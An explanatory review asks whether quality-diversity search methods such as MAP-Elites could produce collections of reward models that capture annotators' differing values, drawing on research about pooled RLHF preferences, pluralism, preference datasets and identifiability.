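# Can quality-diversity search produce reward models that span human value disagreement?

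## Reward models, annotator disagreement and quality-diversity search

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers use these scores to train the language model that writes the responses, called the policy. The reward model is itself trained on the judgments of annotators, who read pairs of responses and pick the better one. Annotators often disagree. Some of this disagreement comes from error or passing taste, and some from values that a person applies consistently across comparisons, but a single score doesn't distinguish between the two.

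Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve candidate solutions by random variation and selection. Most of these programs look for the one best solution, but quality-diversity methods return a collection of solutions that are each good of their kind and differ in ways the user has chosen. Using such a search to produce many reward models, each reflecting different values, might remedy the reliance on a single score.

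### From comparisons to a policy

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model to comparisons collected from annotators. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is typically also a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

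Annotators supply choices, though, and the reward model must output scores. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

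To fit the reward model, the training program computes the probability of each annotator's actual choice under the current scores. The loss for that comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and large when the rejected response scores higher. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, which usually pools the comparisons of all annotators.

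### What pooling does to a 70/30 split

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business. One response recommends a choice, while the other explains the risks without recommending one. Of the annotators who compare the two, 70% prefer the direct answer and 30% prefer the cautious one.

If d is the score of the direct answer minus the score of the cautious one, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, or d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This illustrates a general rule that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states in its discussion of RLHF: training moves the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates observed among people.

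So the pooled reward model gets the vote count right but doesn't record who voted which way. A hundred hesitant annotators who each chose the direct answer seven times in ten would produce the same gap of 0.85 as seventy firm supporters and thirty firm opponents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) makes this criticism of RLHF in general, saying that it fits an average preference and treats variation between people as noise.

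A second loss follows when developers train the policy. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the direct answer. Its expected reward is the score of the cautious answer plus 0.85p, which is highest when p is 1. A policy that maximises only reward therefore gives the direct answer every time, however small the majority that prefers it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a 51/49 split, where the policy never gives the answer that the 49% prefer.

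In practice, developers subtract a penalty from the reward based on the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. For the two answers above, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by 7/3 raised to the power 1/β.

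With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy keeps the 70/30 split. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model, the odds of the direct answer rise to almost 4,800 to 1. If β = 1 but the reference model gives the cautious answer 90% of the time, the trained policy gives the direct answer only 21% of the time, even though most annotators prefer it. So "always" is strictly true only without the penalty, but the penalty doesn't reliably protect minority preferences, because the result depends heavily on how often the unaligned reference model gives each answer.

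Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from reference models built on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one response in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other, perhaps because a text's probability shrinks quickly with its length. They call the outcome preference collapse. Their fix replaces most of the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over different responses. It cut the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by about 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

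That improves the second step of the process but does not change the first. Even a perfect version would reproduce the proportions in the pooled reward model, so a user who values caution would get the direct answer seven times in ten. Giving that user the cautious answer reliably requires some record of the cautious annotators as a group, which a single pooled score cannot contain.

### Three kinds of pluralism

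The standard for doing better depends on how a system should handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, each with a different requirement for a set of reward models.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers, so the would-be founder would read both the recommendation and the case for caution. A set of reward models could support this if it held at least one model for every reasonable position, however few people held it. Someone must still decide which positions are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative to using a set of models, in which RLHF trains one small model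 to present several perspectives by itself.

Steerable pluralism means that the system answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. A set of reward models suits this task almost by design, provided it contains a good model for that perspective and a rule for finding it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among the existing methods for steerable pluralism. Defining a perspective too broadly risks caricature, because it ignores differences among the people who supposedly share it.

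Distributional pluralism requires a system to give each answer as often as the population would. If 70% of people would give the direct answer, the system should give it 70% of the time. Matching these frequencies requires the right weights as well as the right reward models. Weighting one direct and one cautious reward model equally would produce a 50/50 split, which would not match this population.

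Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts 50% for the whole population, but it is badly wrong for both groups. Steering it towards either group would produce the other group's opinions.

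### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would not help represent annotator disagreement. It ranks all candidates on one measure of quality, called fitness, and breeds from the highest-ranked ones, so a model that serves 30% of annotators ranks below one that serves 70%. Quality-diversity search grew out of dissatisfaction with this kind of ranking, for reasons unrelated to human values.

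Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 as a way to avoid dead ends. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. Rewarding the robot for ending near the goal led the search into dead ends that were close to the goal but behind a wall. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from its predecessors. The novelty score is the candidate's average distance, in a space of measured behaviours, from its k nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. Novelty search outperformed rewarding progress toward the objective, both in the mazes and in a second task with a two-legged walker.

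Novelty search selects solutions for being new, regardless of how good they are. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley added a limited form of quality selection by comparing each candidate's fitness only with that of candidates that behaved similarly. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, then simplified the idea to a grid. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the simplest quality-diversity method to explain and one of the best known.

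The user supplies two functions. One is the fitness function. The other computes a descriptor, the handful of measured features along which solutions should differ. In Mouret and Clune's running example the solutions are robot designs, fitness is speed, and the descriptor might consist of height and weight. Cutting each feature into intervals produces a grid of cells, and the grid with its contents is the archive. The algorithm generates some random designs to start with and puts each in its cell. Then it repeats a short loop:

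1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite, the solution that currently holds the cell.
2. Mutate the copy by changing it at random.
3. Score the mutant with the fitness function.
4. Compute the mutant's descriptor, which determines its cell.
5. Keep the mutant if that cell is empty or if its fitness is higher than the resident elite's. Otherwise discard it.

A tall, heavy robot therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots, which makes each cell a niche. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) argues that this local competition is the key innovation of quality-diversity algorithms, and that grids and archives are just one way to implement it.

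Progress in one cell can also lead to progress in others, because a mutant of one elite may land in a different cell and replace the elite there. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment with small neural networks, they found lines of descent that passed through many regions of the grid. They also cite a 2015 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which one shared search found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Mouret and Clune described their data as preliminary, but the comparison matters for reward models because the obvious alternative to a shared search is to train a separate model for each group of people.

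Researchers commonly summarise an archive by its cell coverage and its QD-score. Cell coverage is the share of cells that are occupied. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that could be filled, since physics may rule out certain combinations of height and weight. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitness over all cells, with an empty cell counting as zero. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) use it to compare algorithms in *Quality Diversity*.

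A search can fill every cell of its grid and still score poorly on quality. In one of Pugh and colleagues' mazes, the grid had 1,024 cells and the best possible score was 1,024,000. Most runs of MAP-Elites ended between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 (about 41% of the maximum), because many of the elites were robots that never escaped a trap around the starting point.

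### Value systems as cells

MAP-Elites has already been used to evolve training material for language models. In Röpke, Coward and colleagues' *DÉJÀQ* (2026), the archive holds mathematical problems, sorted into cells by their setting, such as scientific or environmental. Fitness favours problems that the model solves about half the time.

In the proposal for human disagreement, each cell of the grid would instead stand for a value system, a stable pattern in what a person prefers across many contested comparisons. The solutions would be reward models or policies, perhaps in the form of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. Mutation would alter the weights. Fitness would measure how well a reward model predicts people's choices or how well a policy satisfies their preferences, and the descriptor would capture the values the model expresses.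 Policies could answer users directly, but reward models would need a further step to turn scores into responses.

In the example of the would-be founder, a reward model that always ranks the cautious answer first agrees with 30% of the pooled comparisons. A search that ranks it against all other models would discard it. If the archive has a separate cell for models that favour caution, it competes only with those, and the majority's model cannot displace it. The archive would then hold both views, as Overton and steerable pluralism require. It would not record how many people hold each view, however, so distributional pluralism would need the 70/30 split from another source.

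Mouret and Clune write that MAP-Elites is unnecessary where one can move through the feature space directly, without searching blindly for solutions that happen to land in the right place. Developers who already know which annotators share a value system are close to that position, because they can fit one reward model to each group's comparisons by ordinary training. The case for evolutionary search is strongest when nobody knows the groups in advance, or when a model that serves one set of values turns out to be a useful starting point for another.

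## What preference data reveal about annotators' values

Searching for groups that nobody has identified in advance makes sense only if annotators' choices contain evidence of those groups. But annotators may disagree mostly about things other than values, such as length and formatting. Even where their values differ, a dataset may lack the information needed to tell one pattern of values from another.

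### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers read random samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten sources, grouped into four classes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100%.

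| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
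| | One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, mistakes, broken output | 14% | 24% |

Annotators' disagreements about refusals are the most likely to reflect their values. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other rejects the premise. Two refusals can also express different views, for instance when one corrects a prejudiced question and the other only qualifies it.

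The other classes have weaker links to values. When a prompt is underspecified, people disagree about what the user meant. Verbosity is the most frequent source of disagreement, but a person may consistently prefer short answers, so a stable preference isn't necessarily moral or political. Reward models that reproduced the disagreements in HelpSteer2 would differ mainly in how they score length, layout and mistakes.

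These shares are rough. The three researchers who labelled the causes agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6 on both datasets, where 1 means perfect agreement), and a share of 0% in a small sample doesn't rule out rare cases.

A standard reward model's scores are a poor guide to where its annotators disagreed. A model that fitted every win rate exactly would give disputed pairs a smaller score gap than undisputed ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found similar gaps for both, even when they trained models on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice.

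### Datasets that record who chose what

Identifying a value system requires several choices by the same person, which many datasets don't provide. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset, for example, contains about 169,000 comparisons but doesn't record which annotator made each one.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to fill the gap. It covers 1,500 participants from many countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's profile and stated preferences. The prompts deliberately include controversial and value-laden topics.

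*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers safety judgments instead of preferences between responses. The larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the US. For the smaller part, 123 Americans rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers. The majority of these raters disagreed with a safety expert's label in 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe.

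Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is sensible quality control, but it could also remove someone who sincerely finds all the conversations acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. They also found that some demographic traits matter more than others for how people perceive safety.

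Preference data can miss disagreement even when they record who chose what, because the responses may not differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. If the language model writes only secular replies, comparisons between them won't reveal this disagreement.

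To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, a balanced one, and a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") versus self-expression.

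In every country, participants' average positions spread across all four combinations of these values, with a single peak near the centre. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of participants' positions.

The single peak suggests that participants lie along a continuum more than in a few distinct camps. A grid of cells would suit this better than a short list of types, because a grid can divide up a continuous space. But some of the spread is probably due to chance. Each participant's position is based on roughly seven choices per dimension, so someone who chose at random could easily land well away from the centre.

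The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. On average, the share of candidate sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

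Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether this helps models learn values. They took PRISM's prompts, had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever response better fitted a given value, and trained Llama models on those choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models did little better than their starting versions. With negatively correlated responses from a single model, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons against their starting versions. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the test isolates the effect of the candidate responses but doesn't show how well the models fit real annotators.

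The team used this sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, while PRISM has only one annotator per prompt. This overlap lets researchers observe disagreement over the same responses directly, instead of inferring it from answers to different prompts.

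### Training on feedback from different social groups

If social groups differed sharply in their values and members of each group agreed with each other, developers could train one model per group and skip the search. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both conditions. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers generated the responses with an openly available model without safety filtering so that some would be offensive.

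Average ratings differed between groups. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models separately on feedback from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White annotators' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black annotators'. In each case, the better score came from training on feedback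 from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly.

These effects are statistically significant but amount to only 3 to 5 percentage points. Agreement within the groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "conservative feedback" therefore averages over people who often disagree, which repeats the problem of pooling on a smaller scale. Five responses per person are too few to tell whether these disagreements reflect further differences in values or noise.

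Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on all ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority rating and 0.039 for only the responses on which all raters agreed. Having more training examples can't fully explain the advantage of keeping every rating, because using the average rating for each response worked almost as well (0.229). The minority's ratings seem to carry useful information, but this result doesn't show which people form a minority with shared values.

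### Different populations with identical votes

The preference data don't record which choices came from the same person. Suppose people rank three responses, A, B and C. In population 1, half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. In population 2, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so pairwise choices without that record can't distinguish them.

In both populations, every pairwise vote between A, B and C is a tie, even though B is everyone's second choice in population 1 and A is everyone's second choice in population 2. However many people vote, anonymous pairwise votes can't distinguish these populations from each other or from one in which everyone flips a coin.

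Asking each person for two choices, A or B and then B or C, settles the matter:

| One person's two choices | Population 1 | Population 2 | Coin flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| B, then C | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| B, then B | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| A, then C | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The choice of questions matters too. If the two questions were "A or C?" and "B or C?", half of each population would choose C both times and the other half would never choose it. The researcher would learn that people aren't answering at random but couldn't tell population 1 from population 2.

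If developers confused the populations, they might build reward models with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A for users from population 2. Together, the two models would match every vote share exactly, a property called pairwise calibration. But even if each user received the better-fitting model, that model would rank A and B in the wrong order for every user.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) explains that identifiability concerns whether the choice probabilities determine a model's parameters, apart from any difficulties of sampling or computation. More data of the same type can't fix the problem.

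### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general problem as hidden context: anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on the pooled preferences learns to favor answers that leave the grant out, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the aid.

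Pooled training provably ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others in the comparison pool, so the ranking can depend on which alternatives people saw. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked this with estimates based on 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions. Changing how often each alternative appeared altered the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, about 20%.

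Comparisons don't generally reveal how responses rank by their average value to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry, whenever there are at least two types of people and the data don't identify the annotators.

Some invented numbers for the Pell Grant example show why. Suppose 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant by 1 point, and 20% prefer the answer with the grant by 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer without the grant wins about 58% of comparisons, but the answer with the grant scores 1.2 points higher on average. If instead all users prefer the answer without the grant by 0.34 points, it again wins about 58% of comparisons but now also has the higher average, so the win rate alone doesn't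 show which answer is better on average.

Even measuring how much people differ requires knowing which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that no M-estimator, a broad class that includes most practical learning methods, can reliably recover the variance of the score gap between types from anonymous data. Their solution needs two choices by the same person, which can be about different prompts.

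A model trained on pairs of choices by the same person predicts how likely one person is to make both choices. Giving this model the same comparison twice yields an estimate of the average of p², where p is the probability that a person of a given type chooses a particular response. A related query gives the average of p. Subtracting the square of this average from the average of p² gives the variance of p, which can be rescaled to approximate the variance of the score gap. The method thus estimates how consistently people would answer a repeated question without asking anyone the same question twice.

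Even anonymous preference data can contain signs that raters differed in some unrecorded way. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all raters had been told to judge helpfulness, and 77% when all had been told to judge harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two datasets, the figure fell to 53%. The drop reflected the difference in instructions, but the researchers knew this only because they had mixed the data themselves. The same drop could come from conflicting values or from careless raters.

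### What additional answers can establish

A tied vote on a single question has at least three explanations, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) formally separates. People may be choosing at random, they may hold firm and opposite views, or they may have no preference and be guessing because the form requires an answer. Offering a "no preference" option measures the last directly.

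Asking annotators the same question twice measures how much of their disagreement lasts. In the earlier example of the would-be founder, 70% of choices favour the direct answer, so two different annotators will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If everyone is hesitant and chooses the direct answer seven times in ten, each person will also contradict their own earlier choice 42% of the time. If 70% firmly support the direct answer and 30% firmly oppose it, nobody will contradict themselves. The gap between the rate of disagreement with others and the rate of self-contradiction is therefore 0 percentage points in the first case and 42 in the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap is exactly half of their measure of lasting disagreement.

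The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying preference is fixed. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it would seem to have a firm preference even when they are undecided.

Repeating a question is also not enough to find value systems, because only answers to different questions show which preferences occur together. In the example with three responses, everyone in both populations would answer a repeated question the same way. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to identify the population's average preferences but not the spread around them, while two per person are enough to identify the entire distribution.

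The first half of that result seems to contradict the finding that comparisons don't reveal average value, but it rests on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues treat each person's preferences as a direction in the space of response features, which gives everyone preferences of the same overall strength. This rules out a small group with very strong preferences, as in the Pell Grant example. They also assume that researchers can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. The Community Alignment survey suggests that ordinary sampling from language models produces far less varied responses than this requires.

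Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three responses. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which the values people assign to different responses follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that best-of-three choices can identify the correlations between those values, while pairwise votes can't. In the example above, one such question would separate the populations, since nobody in population 1 would pick B and nobody in population 2 would pick A.

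Existing datasets meet these requirements to different degrees. In the smaller part of DICES, every rater judged the same 350 conversations, so the raters are easy to compare, but their judgments concern only safety. PRISM and Community Alignment cover a wider range of preferences and record which choices came from the same person. However, annotators in both often wrote their own prompts, so two people with the same values may never have judged the same responses. Finding the values they share then depends on a model that generalises across prompts, such as one that infers annotator types.

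No search method can recover value systems that its data don't distinguish. If a quality-diversity search measures fitness by agreement with the anonymous votes in population 1, all six rankings of A, B and C have the same fitness, because each agrees with half of the votes. If the descriptor also gives each ranking its own cell, the search can fill all six cells with equally fit reward models. People hold only two of those rankings, and a longer run or a finer grid wouldn't show which two.

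Outside information could narrow the choice. The underlying language model may have learned from its training text which opinions tend to go together, and researchers could use a questionnaire to ask annotators about their values. But a search that relies on what the language model learned can only propose value systems that people might hold, and checking whether the annotators hold them still takes several answers from each person.

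## Sorting reward models by the values they express

Even with data that distinguish value systems, a search needs a descriptor that sorts reward models into cells by their values. A good descriptor would put the direct and cautious models from the would-be founder example in different cells. It would also put two models with the same values in the same cell, even if they differed in tone or accuracy, so that the search kept only the better one.

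Height and weight are easy to measure in a robot, but a reward model has no obvious equivalent.

### Fixed objectives and reward code

The simplest descriptor scores each model on objectives the developers choose in advance. EvoPref, covered in the next section, uses helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. These axes separate models that trade off the objectives differently, such as one that favours refusing risky requests and one that favours answering them, but not models that reflect different views of what an objective means. A religious and a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss may be equally helpful, harmless and honest on average. Models that prefer opposite replies would then share a cell, and the search would discard one of them.

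When the reward function is a program, its code can provide the descriptor. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) introduced LIMEN, which runs MAP-Elites over pairs of short Python programs for training robots and other agents in simulation. One program determines what the agent observes, and the other computes its reward. A language model rewrites an existing pair, then LIMEN trains agents from scratch with the new pair and uses their success rate as the pair's fitness. The grid's axes are the size of the observation, up to 512 numbers, and the number of nodes in the reward program's syntax tree, a measure of the code's complexity.

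Each run tried only 30 candidates and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. On two of the harder gridworld tasks, the best evolved pairs reached success rates of 97% and 76%, while 30 pairs that the language model wrote independently averaged 2.1% and 0.8%. The independent pairs had neither feedback nor selection, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grid contributed.

LIMEN's cells contain no information about values, and its designers didn't intend them to. The reward programs "2 × directness + caution" and "directness + 2 × caution" have syntax trees of the same size but would rank the two answers to the would-be founder in opposite orders. Adding a term to a program and subtracting it again could move the program to another cell without changing any score. Neural reward models for chatbots often share one architecture and differ only in their weights, so they can't be sorted by code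 structure.

### Text embeddings

A descriptor could instead use the responses that a reward model favours, such as those of a policy trained on it. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used embeddings to sort stories and programs written by a language model. It compressed each embedding from 768 numbers to two and added features computed directly from the text. These were sentiment, formality and readability for stories, and length, complexity and programming style (such as recursive or iterative) for programs.

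On a set of Python problems, the system filled 41% of its cells, compared with 28% for an earlier quality-diversity method. The QD-score fell by 19% when the descriptor used only the embedding and by 27% when it used only the explicit features, so both contribute.

Such cells can distinguish a cheerful story from a bleak one, but they may not separate advice to leave a job from advice to keep it, since the two can share a topic, a tone and most of their vocabulary. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that embedding models instructed to find arguments on one side of an issue retrieved arguments on the right topic regardless of side. Further training on difficult examples made the models more sensitive to stance but could make them worse at matching the topic. A more balanced set of examples, including arguments rewritten to take the opposite side, improved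 both abilities, especially in one of the models.

An embedding can therefore learn to separate opposite stances, but it needs examples of which texts should count as different. These examples could come from people or from a language model that labels each text. A later section examines the false niches that labelling by a language model can create.

### Learning similarity from human judgments

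*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced QDHF, which learns a descriptor from similarity judgments. A judge sees a reference item and two others, and picks the one more like the reference.

A feature extractor first turns each item into a list of numbers. A linear projection then compresses the list to a few coordinates (two in all of their experiments), which serve as the descriptor. Suppose the judge finds item 2 more similar to item 1 than item 3 is. If D is the distance between two items' coordinates, the loss is

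max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3)).

The loss is zero when the distance from item 1 to item 3, D(1, 3), exceeds the distance from item 1 to item 2, D(1, 2), by at least the margin m. With m = 1, D(1, 2) = 2 and D(1, 3) = 2.5, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the projection to widen the gap between the two distances.

Judgments about the random solutions at the start of a search may be a poor guide to the better solutions found later. QDHF therefore collects new judgments on solutions from the archive, retrains the projection and sorts the solutions again. It fits the projection four times in total, the last time halfway through the run.

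Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on two tasks with a known correct descriptor: the position of a robot arm's tip in one, and a robot's final position in a maze in the other. A program used the true positions to answer 1,000 similarity questions for the arm and 200 for the maze. The researchers then re-sorted the solutions by true position to compute a QD-score.

All the solutions QDHF found during its search scored 72.5 out of 100 on the arm task, close to the 74.8 of a search that used the true positions, but those left in its final archive scored only 56.4. In the maze, QDHF scored 42.0 for all solutions and 22.5 for the final archive, while the search with true positions scored 42.7 for both. QDHF evidently found many solutions that it did not keep, presumably because the learned descriptor put them in the same cell as others. A search over reward models could likewise find a model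 that serves a minority and then discard it.

The third task used the image generator Stable Diffusion to find varied images that match a text prompt. Here the answers came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of about 20,000 image triplets. In a blind study, 58% of responses favored QDHF's images and 32% favored the best-matching images from ordinary sampling. Two-thirds rated QDHF's images as more diverse.

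Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, developed a similar method, DivHF, at about the same time. A judge sees three items and picks the most similar pair and the most different pair, which ranks all three possible pairs. The two chosen pairs always have one item in common. If items 1 and 2 are the most similar and items 1 and 3 the most different, DivHF gives this judgment the probability

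P = exp(λs(1, 2)) / (exp(λs(1, 2)) + exp(λs(1, 3))),

where s is the cosine similarity between two items' descriptors and λ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to pairs of items, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of P. With λ = 2 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, P is 73%.

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated walking robots. The correct descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground, and a program used it to answer questions about 25,000 triples. The table compares DivHF with a version that uses QDHF's loss and with an autoencoder, which learns a descriptor without similarity judgments. Guessing would rank all three pairs correctly 17% of the time.

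| Robot | Correct rankings: autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF | QD-score, as a share of the score with the true descriptor: autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 40% | 29% | 48% |

Similarity judgments clearly help, but DivHF reached only about a third to a half of the QD-score possible with the true descriptor. DivHF's advantage over QDHF is less certain than it appears in the table, because Wang and colleagues used only QDHF's loss and left out its repeated retraining.

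Neither team had people answer questions about the solutions during the search. This would be harder with reward models than with images, because people can't tell how similar two models are by looking at their weights. Judges would have to compare how the models rank the same responses, and answering thousands of such questions would take a lot of work.

### When judges disagree about similarity

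Both methods pool their judgments as if everyone had the same idea of similarity. Imagine three answers to the would-be founder. Answer 1 is short and recommends starting the business, answer 2 is short and cautious, and answer 3 is long and recommends starting the business. Judges who go by length will find answer 2 more similar to answer 1, and judges who go by the advice will choose answer 3. If 60% go by length, QDHF's average loss for this question is

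0.6 max(0, m + g) + 0.4 max(0, m − g), where g = D(1, 2) − D(1, 3).

This loss is lowest at g = −m, a gap that would also give zero loss if everyone judged by length, so the other 40% have no effect on the result. DivHF's loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the 60% vote share, so it reflects the size of the majority but still treats length as the bigger difference.

A two-dimensional descriptor can represent both length and advice, but pooled answers like these would stretch it along length and compress it along advice, leaving fewer cells to represent the difference in values. A majority could plausibly judge by length, since verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in the two preference datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied.

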